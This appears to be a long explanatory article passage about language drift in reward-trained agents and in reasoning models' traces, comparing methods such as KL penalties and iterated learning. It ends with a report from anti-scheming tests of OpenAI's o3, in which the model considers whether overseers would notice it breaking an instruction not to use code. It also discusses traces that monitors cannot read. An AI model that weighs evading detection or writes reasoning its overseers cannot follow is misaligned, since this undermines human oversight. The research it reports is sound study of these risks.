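Unlike Kirby's learners, who start from nothing, these students keep what they have learned. The paper cites mathematical work showing that with new learners in every generation, the language eventually reflects the learners' own tendencies rather than the starting language, so this approach would not preserve English. The researchers also tried resetting the student to its original, human-trained state in each round, but its task score soon stopped improving.

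### Results in two games

The small game used the 3,125 objects described above. The agents learned the correct words from only 10 objects, trained for reward on 30 others, and were tested on the rest. They started at about 65% both for using the right words and for identifying the objects' properties.

Training on the reward alone raised both the task score and the language score, so the reward doesn't always push agents away from a human language. If most of the words are already right, learning the rest can be the easiest way to earn more reward. But the task score ended above the language score, which means the listener was recovering some properties from the wrong words. In one case, the speaker gradually replaced the correct word for a value with the word for another value. Supervised self-play had the same gap, and its language score became unstable late in training, perhaps because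 the agents overfitted to the 10 human-labelled objects. Seeded iterated learning ended with much higher task and language scores than either method.

The researchers then used the French, English and German translation game. The table gives averages over five runs, with each run measured at its best German score. The last column shows how often a separate network, given the English message, found the right photo among 20. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

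| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photo found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
| Reward alone | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Reward alone, message length capped | 23.4 | 26.9 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
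| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

With the reward alone, the English score fell by 14.9 points here, compared with 10.2 in the paper's main text. Capping message length recovered more than half of the 14.9 points and barely lowered the German score, so repetition accounted for much of the drop.

The weights for supervised self-play are values of $\alpha$ in the quantity that training reduces:

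$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the German translation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}$ is the error in reproducing human translations from the original training data. A weight of 0.1 was too small to protect the English. A weight of 1 protected it without lowering the German score. A weight of 5 improved the English by another point but lowered the German score by 2.7 points. Developers therefore have to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

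Seeded iterated learning kept the English score at its starting level and had the highest German score. A separate language model also assigned higher probability to the speaker's messages after this training than to those from before the game. But the network picked the right photo no more often than before, so the method improved fluency without improving meaning. Both methods still produced errors with rare words.

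Imitation protected the agents' English only while the rounds continued. When the researchers stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training with the reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising.

The paper's appendix reports that 22 people also compared the translations in pairs, although *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, says that no human evaluation took place. When participants could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to training on the reward alone in 88% of comparisons, and to the original speaker in 60%. When they saw only the English, they preferred the original speaker to both methods. This suggests that the trained speakers conveyed the captions better but wrote slightly worse English, which the automatic fluency score had missed.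 However, although training on the reward alone clearly did worse, the other differences between the methods were too small to be conclusive with so few comparisons. Human captions easily beat all of the methods.

### Combining the two methods

Further experiments by much of the same team revealed weaknesses in both methods. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that supervised self-play protected the English for about 150,000 training steps, after which the English score suddenly collapsed. This happened repeatedly. Raising $\alpha$ delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. The table above may not show the collapse because its results come from the point in each run where the German score was best, rather than from the end of the run.

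Lu and colleagues looked for the cause in the two training signals, the reward and the human examples. Each signal gives a direction in which to change the speaker's parameters, and the cosine of the angle between the directions measures how far they agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The cosine stayed near 0 for most of the run and began to turn negative when the English collapsed, which means the two signals had started to conflict. One possible reason is that the human examples came from TED talks and the game used photo captions, which have different vocabularies. The timing is consistent with the conflict causing the collapse but doesn't establish that it did.

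Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its speaker became worse at modelling human English. Given a French caption, it assigned a much lower probability to the English that a person had written. Its messages were still fluent and accurate enough to score well, so a score based only on a model's output would not reveal this decline.

The combined method adds the human examples to the teacher's training, and the student still imitates the teacher. This keeps the teacher closer to human English, and the student is never trained on two conflicting signals. The combined method prevented the late collapse and had the highest English score of the methods Lu and colleagues compared, with a German score similar to those of the two methods it combines. It also raised the probability assigned to human translations, though not to the level of supervised self-play. Mixing human examples directly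 into the student's imitation data worked less well and was sensitive to the proportions.

The extra computing time was modest. A run of 200,000 steps took 17 hours with the reward alone, 18 with seeded iterated learning, and 24 with either supervised self-play or both methods combined.

Short experiments can also be misleading, since a run that ended at 100,000 steps would have shown no sign of the late collapse. Sullivan and Koller prove that purely supervised training on a fixed set of texts can move a model only a limited distance from human language, while outcome reward sets no such limit. That guarantee doesn't cover the two methods here, because supervised self-play adds a reward to the human examples, and in seeded iterated learning the teacher writes new examples every round.

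### Letting the reward choose but not write

A more restrictive approach is to freeze the model that writes the messages and use the reward only to choose among its suggestions. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this in the game where a speaker describes one of two pictures. They trained a captioning model on 10,000 simple cartoon scenes with about six human captions each. The model's only input is the target picture, so it has no information about how that picture differs from the other one.

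For each target, the frozen model writes 20 captions. A second, trainable model sees both pictures and picks the caption to send. In the version that worked best with people, the score of a caption $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) \;\propto\; p(\text{target} \mid s, \text{both pictures}) \times p(s \mid \text{target})$$

The first factor, which the reward trains, estimates how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading the caption. The second factor is the probability the frozen model assigns to the caption, which favors ordinary descriptions. If both pictures show Mike, a character in the scenes, wearing a hat, "Mike has a hat" is true but scores low on the first factor. "Mike is holding a ball" scores higher if the other picture has no ball. Another version directly estimated how well each caption suited the pair of pictures, without modelling the listener's choice.

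The researchers measured each kind of drift separately. For structural drift, they used the probability of a message under a language model that saw no picture. For semantic drift, they used its probability under a model that did see the target, and counted how many words and three-word runs it shared with the human captions. For pragmatic drift, they compared the success of the listener that had trained with the speaker against that of people reading the same messages. They collected 400 human judgments for each speaker, with these results on the harder picture pairs:

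| Speaker | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Private code learned from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioning model trained on reward and captions together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward chooses by fit to the pictures | 92% | 81% |
| Reward chooses by modelling the listener | 83% | 86% |

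People guessing between two pictures would be right half the time, so the private code gave them no information. More surprisingly, retraining the captioning model on the reward made it less useful to people. One of its messages was "it is camping" followed by "camping" over and over. Training it on human captions at the same time did not bring people's success rate back to its original level. Giving the captions ten times more weight reduced the repetition, but people still succeeded only 69% of the time.

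Choosing among captions avoided most of this damage. The version that modelled the listener did significantly better with people than the captioning model alone, and its messages were almost as fluent. The other version sometimes used words oddly, such as "tree" for the ground. The frozen model can write a wrong caption by chance, and if training rewards choosing such captions, they can take on a private meaning.

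Pragmatic drift also occurred in a test where the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When the reward trained only the choosing model and the listener's existing language skills, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When the reward could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener rose to 96% and human listeners fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when both pictures showed Mike in a hat. The trained listener still picked the right picture because the two agents had given the sentence a private meaning.

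Freezing the listener helped some speakers but not others. The researchers trained a listener on captions selected to distinguish the target from the other picture, then kept it fixed while it provided the reward. People's success rate rose from 81% to 86% with the version that chose by fit, barely changed with the version that modelled the listener, and fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker trained on reward and captions together. A frozen listener stops the pair from adapting to each other, but a speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's quirks, as Facebook's bargaining bots did.

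The main drawback of this approach is that it can't improve what the frozen model writes. If a useful sentence has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, at least one of 20 samples will contain it 88% of the time. If it has a 1% chance, the figure falls to 18%. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that the method will do poorly with more general language models, whose samples may not suit the task. The same limit would apply to a reasoning model if the solution to a hard problem almost never appeared in its samples before reinforcement learning.

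### Training one listener on several tasks

The methods described so far preserve language by controlling what agents write or imitate. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) asked in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* whether training on varied tasks could by itself keep the meanings of words stable. In their setup, an instructor agent gives orders in English and an executor agent carries them out.

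They first proved a result for a very small game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue". The executor pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle, and blue for the square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The chance of success is

$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

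The agents succeed if both use the words properly or if both reverse them. Training raises each of the probabilities $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ when the other is above ½ and lowers it when the other is below ½. Jacob and colleagues show that both rise to 1 if they add up to more than 1 at the start, and both fall to 0 if they add up to less. In the second case, the agents end up playing perfectly with "push red" meaning blue. An executor that starts at 0.6 understands English better than chance, but if its instructor starts at 0.3, both will still end up reversing the words.

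We can add a second task with the opposite rule, where the triangle needs blue and the square needs red. Each task has its own instructor, but the two instructors share the executor. If both start out saying "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square 30% of the time, the original instructor is mostly wrong and the new one is mostly right, so their effects on the executor cancel out. Because the executor slightly favors the English meanings, each instructor learns the words its own task requires. Once they begin to learn, both push the executor further toward English. With this setup, any executor that starts above ½ ends at 1, wherever the instructors start.

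The guarantee depends on the two instructors starting out the same. Under the same equations, if the executor starts at 0.6 and the second instructor says "push red" for the triangle more often than the first by a margin of more than about 0.14, the meanings still reverse. The proof shows how variety can stabilize meaning, but it also assumes exactly opposite tasks and agents with one adjustable number each, so the result may not hold in other settings.

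The larger experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game where players gather resources, build armies and attack an opponent's base. One agent, the instructor, gave instructions, and another, the executor, acted on them. Both first learned from 76,045 human instructions paired with the actions people took in response. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common instructions, so grammar could not drift, but the executor could change what it did in response. The researchers then trained some executors on one version of the game and others on three versions that differed in which units were strong against which others. Each version had its own instructor.

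After 15,000 games per version, the executor trained on three versions won 76.5% of its games under the original rules, compared with 65.7% for the one trained on the original version alone. But the three-version executor had played 45,000 games in total, and the single-version executor won 86.9% after that many. For the same total training, variety therefore somewhat lowered performance in any one game, but it also produced an executor that could play the other two.

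To test for drift, Jacob and colleagues paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. An executor that has kept the human meanings should do better with this partner. The three-version executor won 60.7% of games and the single-version one won 48.4%, but the gap nearly disappeared when the single-version executor got the same total training and won 59.2%. In three similar tests with other unfamiliar instructors, the three-version executor's advantage at equal total training was 2 to 4 percentage points. Win rates are an imprecise measure of drift because extra practice also makes an executor better at fighting.

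A more direct test compared the type of unit named in an instruction with the type the executor built. The probabilities of building the wrong type, summed over all the types named, came to 2.98 for the single-version executor and 1.98 for the three-version one, a reduction of about a third. Many systematic mismatches remained. "Swordman" shifted toward "spearman" more than other words did, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that misread the order won more often and the reward reinforced the misreading. In the translation game, by contrast, "punk" had no obvious advantage over "child", the word it replaced.

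Reasoning models also train on many tasks, but the argument only partly applies to them. In the small game, the executor sees only the message, so a word has to mean the same thing in both tasks. A reasoning model reads its trace together with the question, so it could in principle use "hence" one way for algebra and another way for code without the two uses conflicting.

The table compares the methods' effects on the task with those of training on the reward alone, unless it says otherwise.

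| Method | What it anchors | Human data needed | Effect on task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised self-play | Grammar and meaning, until a late collapse in long runs | Examples throughout training | German BLEU +0.2 at weight 1, −2.5 at weight 5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | Grammar and meaning, while the procedure continues | Examples before the reward training only | German BLEU +1.2 |
| The two combined | Grammar and meaning, without the late collapse | Examples throughout training | Similar to both parent methods |
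| Reward chooses among a frozen model's captions | Grammar and most literal meaning, but not how a partner interprets a message | Captions to train the frozen model | Success with people 81% to 86%, against 62% for retraining on the reward |
| One executor for several tasks | Meaning, in part; a fixed list of sentences kept the grammar | Instructions paired with actions, before the reward training only | Win rate 76.5%, against 65.7% for one task with equal games per task, or 86.9% with equal total games |

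## What does a penalty for leaving the original model do?

The KL penalty, rather than any of the methods above, became the usual way to keep large language models close to human language. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) calls it by far the most popular approach. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. Whenever the model in training writes something, the training program also calculates how probable the same text is under the reference model. The more probable the text is under the model in training than under the reference model, the more the program deducts from the reward.

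### Which kinds of drift it stops

With the penalty, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[r(x)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $p(x)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are its probabilities under the model in training and the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts that the model in training writes, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a trace is ten times as probable under the model in training as under the reference model, the penalty is $\beta \times \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

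The penalty rewards text that is probable under the reference model, much like the fluency reward Lee and colleagues used in the translation game. It also rewards variety, because the penalty for a text is smaller if the model being trained seldom writes it.

The model that maximizes $J$ has a simple form:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\; e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that $p^*$ maximizes $J$. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves $J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term is fixed. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when $p = p^*$.

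Suppose the reference model answers a question in plain English 99% of the time and in an odd shorthand 1% of the time, and the shorthand earns 0.1 more reward. The formula multiplies the shorthand's odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 2.7, and the shorthand's share rises to 2.7%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000, and the share rises to 99.6%.

| β | Share of shorthand if it earns no extra reward | Share if it earns 0.1 more | Extra reward needed to reach a 50% share |
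|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.6% | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 1% | over 99.99% | 0.0046 |

If the shorthand earns no extra reward, the factor is 1, and the shorthand's share stays at 1% for any $\beta$ above zero. So the penalty stops drift that brings no extra reward, but only slows or limits drift that does. In the game with four objects, a KL penalty would have pushed the agents back to English after an accidental swap.

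With a small $\beta$, the shorthand needs only a tiny advantage in reward to become common. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the shorthand reaches half of all traces once it is right about half a percentage point more often. The penalty grows with the number of unusual words in a trace, but the advantage needed to offset it stays small. A trace with 20 unusual words, each ten times less probable than the plain alternative, starts out 10²⁰ times less probable than the plain version. At $\beta = 0.001$, it still becomes equally probable if its average reward is 0.046 higher.

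The penalty averages over what the model writes, whereas Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift averages over what people write, so the penalty rises less when a phrasing disappears. If the reference model uses two phrasings equally often and training eliminates one of them, the penalty is only $0.69\beta$. But drift and reward trade off here too, because the best model's average reward rises as $\beta$ falls.

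### Why developers adopted it

Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They first trained a network to imitate examples, then trained it on a reward based on music theory while penalizing it for moving away from its imitation-trained version. Jaques and other colleagues later used related methods for dialogue.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, trained a second network to predict those choices, and used its predictions as the reward. In a simpler test with a smaller GPT-2, a classifier trained on product reviews scored how positive each continuation sounded. Ziegler and colleagues say that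 training on this score without a constraint would make the continuations incoherent. With the penalty, allowing more divergence from the original model raised the reward but made the text less natural.

In this work, the penalty served to keep the text varied and close to the kind of text the reward network had learned to judge. It also kept the continuations coherent and on topic, because the human judges rated only style.

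Runs with the same $\beta$ could drift by quite different amounts, so the team sometimes set a target for the divergence instead. The program raised $\beta$ by up to 2% per update when the divergence was too high and lowered it when it was too low. For positive continuations, the target was 10 over 24 tokens, which allows each token to be, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as under the reference model.

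*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why text degenerates without the penalty. If one text has the highest reward, a model that maximizes reward alone writes that text every time, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. In practice, models lose fluency and variety and begin to repeat themselves. With the penalty, training resembles updating a belief. The reference model represents the initial belief about what to write, the reward is the evidence, and $\beta$ determines how much weight the evidence gets.

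A vast number of traces lead to the right answer, and an outcome reward scores them all equally. Any mixture of these traces is therefore equally good without the penalty, whether or not people can read them. When the penalty is added, the best model uses them in the same proportions as the reference model.

An explicit penalty may add less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that using one often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Common policy gradient methods also restrict how far the model can move in a single update, even without the penalty. But this restriction doesn't pull the model back towards its starting point, so thousands of small updates can still carry it far away.

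### Pulling the model back

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset, a method that periodically resets the model during training. The program keeps a running average of the model's parameters. At each reset, it replaces the current model with this average and restarts the average from the original model. This removes some of the model's drift but keeps much of what it has learned.

They tested the method in the French, English and German translation game, using larger networks than the earlier experiments and five runs per method. Their KL penalty compared the speaker's messages with a separate model of English that wasn't given the French text.

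| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| Reward alone | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| KL penalty | 30.8 | 33.2 |
| Supervised self-play | 35.2 | 32.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 27.3 | 28.2 |
| Elastic Reset, with a very small KL penalty | 36.3 | 32.9 |

The KL penalty recovered only 1.2 of the 6.7 points of English lost under the reward alone. Elastic Reset recovered all 6.7 points but lost 0.3 points of German. Seeded iterated learning, which had the best German score in its own paper, did worse here than the reward alone on both measures. The team had tuned it extensively and consulted its inventors, so its earlier success may depend on details of the original setup.

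Final scores can mislead because developers usually stop training before drift becomes severe, and the ranking of methods may depend on when they stop. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore plotted a trade-off curve of the best English score each method reached at each German score. Elastic Reset had the highest English score at every German score it reached.

They drew the same kind of curve for a small GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. A larger $\beta$ gave a better trade-off but slowed training. Elastic Reset without a KL penalty matched the best result obtained with the penalty. They also trained a larger model, LLaMA-7B, to answer technical questions. With the KL penalty alone, the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 11.0% to 7.8%. Adding Elastic Reset kept the share at 11.0%. These two tests measured drift by perplexity and lost skills,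 and did not check whether people could follow the text. The timing of the resets also matters, and they chose it by judging when the model had begun to overfit.

### What reasoning-model training does now

DeepSeek also used periodic resets, but it reset the reference model to the current model rather than the reverse. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero and says the team replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, the team wanted to leave room for exploration while keeping training stable.

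Each time the reference model is replaced, the penalty stops counting the drift up to that point. In the example with the shorthand, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training reaches the optimum before each replacement. The shorthand's odds grow by a factor of 2.7 in every period, so its share is 2.7% after one period, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Ten periods at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one at 0.01. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods, so its penalty of 0.001 could have been as weak overall as a fixed one of about 0.00004. Replacement also preserves unrewarded habits that grow by chance during a period, because the next reference model has them too and the penalty no longer works against them.

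These figures are only a rough guide to GRPO, DeepSeek's method. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), both its reward term and its penalty differ from those in some better-known methods. For example, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which more than doubles them relative to the penalty when 4 of 16 attempts are right. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese despite the penalty, and DeepSeek added a separate reward for language consistency when it trained R1.

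Many later recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, argues that the penalty makes sense when the aim is to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far, but is unnecessary when a model is learning to write long traces, because that model can move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO*. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets $\beta$ to zero because the penalty would hinder the search for strategies that its starting model rarely produces, such as stopping early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because the reference model and the model in training didn't fit together in the memory of the team's two graphics processors.

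Dropping the penalty is reasonable as far as performance is concerned. Ziegler and colleagues needed it partly because their reward came from a network that might misjudge unfamiliar text, which isn't a problem for a program that checks a mathematical answer. But they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, and checking only the answer can't do that. *DAPO*'s observation that reasoning models move far from their starting point doesn't establish that people can still read their reasoning.

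Other recipes keep some penalty. *Through the Valley* (2025) sets the coefficient at 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's, and *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) uses a frozen reference model throughout. Developers of the largest commercial models may train their models differently from any of these research recipes.

Removing the penalty has had mixed effects on performance. In *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), it raised average scores on mathematics and science tests by 2.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 1.9 points for one with 7 billion. Removing it had smaller effects in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), where average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.0% with standard GRPO but fell from 54.1% to 53.3% with the paper's own reward. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained models to reason before translating, outputs began to lengthen without the penalty, but much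 of the improvement in translation had come earlier.

The penalty mattered more in *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), where a model assigned hospital cases to diagnosis-related groups. Training without the penalty often collapsed, but the runs that finished scored higher than runs with it. Developers who want the best score can discard the collapsed runs, so the risk of collapse alone may not persuade them to keep the penalty.

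These comparisons concern accuracy, length and stability. The closest evidence on readability comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model's reward was 1 for a correct sentence, minus a penalty for each token. Many sentences could include or omit an optional word, as in "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". Both versions were correct, but the shorter one was penalized for one fewer token.

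With $\beta = 0.04$ and a length penalty of 0.01 per token, the formula predicts that the odds of omitting "that" will be multiplied by $e^{0.01/0.04}$, or about 1.3. A model that originally omitted the word 50% of the time would end up omitting it 56% of the time. With a length penalty of 0.1 per token, it would omit it 92% of the time. Consistent with this, Clark and colleagues found that the shorter forms spread gradually as the length penalty increased. With no KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. The KL penalty also made each training step about 12% slower.

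In runs with no length charge and no KL penalty, neither form had an advantage, and the share of short forms ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this random drift. Without the penalty, a length charge also made the model prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", a choice it hadn't been trained on. The preference for short forms didn't spread to this choice when the penalty was in place.

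However, all of these sentences are still easy to read, and they were the model's final output rather than its reasoning. The experiment shows that the penalty can limit small changes in grammar, but it did not test whether the penalty would keep a long reasoning trace legible.

### Familiar words and odd starting points

The penalty depends only on how probable the words are, and the fluency reward that Lee and colleagues used had the same weakness. But a modern reference model has more information than their language model had, because its input includes the question and the earlier part of the trace. An irrelevant sentence about democracy in the middle of an algebra problem would be improbable, so it would receive a large penalty.

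But a familiar phrase can acquire a new function with almost no penalty. If "let me double-check" becomes a cue to switch methods, the phrase may be no more frequent than before, and a change of method after it may already be likely under the reference model. The penalty is also small in Sullivan and Koller's case of a trace that would mislead a person but not the model. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% after such a trace, and the trained model gives it nearly 100%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty for that increase is about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for the right answer.

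The reference model's traces also have to be readable. If it writes the odd shorthand 60% of the time and neither style earns more reward, the penalty holds the share at 60%. Even if plain English earned 0.1 more, a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would leave the shorthand at 36%. This matters for models that learned to reason by imitating traces from an earlier model. *Learning When to Think* started from such a model, so a KL penalty would have tied the trained model to the habits its starting model had copied, whether or not people could read them.

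## How readable are the traces of reasoning models today?

Some models write traces that anyone with the right background can follow, while others use words in ways that puzzle even researchers who study them. Measured readability also depends heavily on the method. Researchers have asked language models to grade traces, counted odd words and foreign characters, and tested whether a weaker model can use the text. Each method detects some kinds of drift away from readable language and misses others. For many commercial models, only the developer and a few partners can apply these methods, because everyone else sees at most a summary of the trace.

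### Traces graded by a language model

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. To test R1, Jose took 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the legibility of every trace. Higher scores meant less legible text.

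R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then returned to coherent language in their final answers. One R1 trace ended, "Thereforexxx after lengthy reasoning, the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot", and the model then answered 2. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained to imitate R1's traces. Claude models were noticeably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible, and traces became less legible as questions got harder. Jose warned that monitors might therefore be least reliable when people most need them.

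Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model answer, by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and having the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the gibberish was useful to the models. But the cut also leaves the model with less reasoning overall. If a trace turns to gibberish halfway through and then becomes legible again for a decisive calculation, the cut removes that calculation too. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing the gibberish itself.

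### The same model on another company's computers

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host AI models. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot through OpenRouter, found its traces nearly always fluent and suspected that the host was causing the unreadable traces. Some hosts configure R1 badly, which makes it produce strings of unrelated words in both its traces and its replies. Jose at first answered that the hosts with readable traces seemed to be those running a quantized R1, a version that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

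In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code and changed only the company hosting R1, from Targon to Novita. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies ran the model at the same 8-bit precision.

| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
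| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% is nostalgebraist's count from the data Jose shared. Jose's paper gives 29.4%, which nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce. The contrast with Novita is large either way, because no trace from Novita scored above 5.

Error rates are useful here because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. On the questions where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more, Targon's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Most likely, something was damaging the model on Targon's computers, causing both the gibberish and the extra mistakes. Running R1 on DeepSeek's own service would settle the matter, but DeepSeek no longer offers it there.

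Jose found this "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose added that it would have been better to check how well each host's R1 performed than to rely on OpenRouter's labels. Jose thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident.

They still differed somewhat over what the wrong answers meant. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning can help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. Nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was worse than readable reasoning, which the rerun supports. Jose's cutting test compared the gibberish with stopping early. Nostalgebraist doubted that the gibberish was better but did not test this. Jose had also drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions to see whether more legible traces were more often right. There was very little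 correlation overall, although many individual questions showed a positive or negative one.

The hosting problem might also explain part of the link between difficulty and legibility. Harder questions usually lead to longer traces, and a random fault is more likely to occur in a longer trace. If the fault had a 5% chance of starting in each 1,000 tokens, it would affect about 10% of 2,000-token traces and 40% of 10,000-token traces. Legibility would then appear to fall with difficulty even if difficulty had no effect on how the model writes.

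Nostalgebraist reran the experiment only for R1. DeepSeek saw R1-Zero mix English and Chinese in its traces during training, so a hosting fault of this kind can't explain the mixing. The evidence that R1 writes gibberish is now weak, but there is still good evidence that R1-Zero's traces lost some readability.

### What a judge counts as illegible

Another problem with the method is that its scores combine real damage to the language with technical difficulty and long-windedness. Of the three Novita traces that scored 5, GPT-4o marked one down for using SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of letters, because it might confuse readers who don't know it. It marked another down for repetitive explanations and the third for a convoluted passage about naming a chemical, though a chemist could follow all of this.

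Jose had heard similar feedback, that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, but thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, also describes the limits of such graders and how hard it is to reproduce the strange reasoning that people have seen in OpenAI's models using open models.

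A judge can also err in the other direction, by rating a fluent sentence as fully readable when it uses "punk" to mean "child", as Lee and colleagues' translation agent did. An average score can therefore make a trace about a chemistry problem look less readable than it is, and a trace whose words have changed meaning look more readable.

### Familiar words with new meanings

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, is the best-documented case of the second kind. In its traces, it uses some English words far more often than people do, including "overshadow", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade". Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, compared o3's vocabulary with ordinary web text and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more frequent in o3's traces. With an increase that large, a word that appears once in every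 10 million words on the web would appear about six times in every 1,000 words of a trace.

These words became more common while OpenAI was training o3 with reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, also describes the sharp rise, which was even faster on GPQA questions than on alignment tests. So o3 didn't use these words only when it might have had something to hide.

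In one test, the instructions told a version of o3 from late in this training not to use code for intermediate calculations. The model considered whether anyone would notice if it did, and wrote, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Every word is in the dictionary, and the word order is nearly normal. But "vantage" doesn't mean a record, and a reader has to work out from the context that the phrase probably means something like "a record of the conversation".

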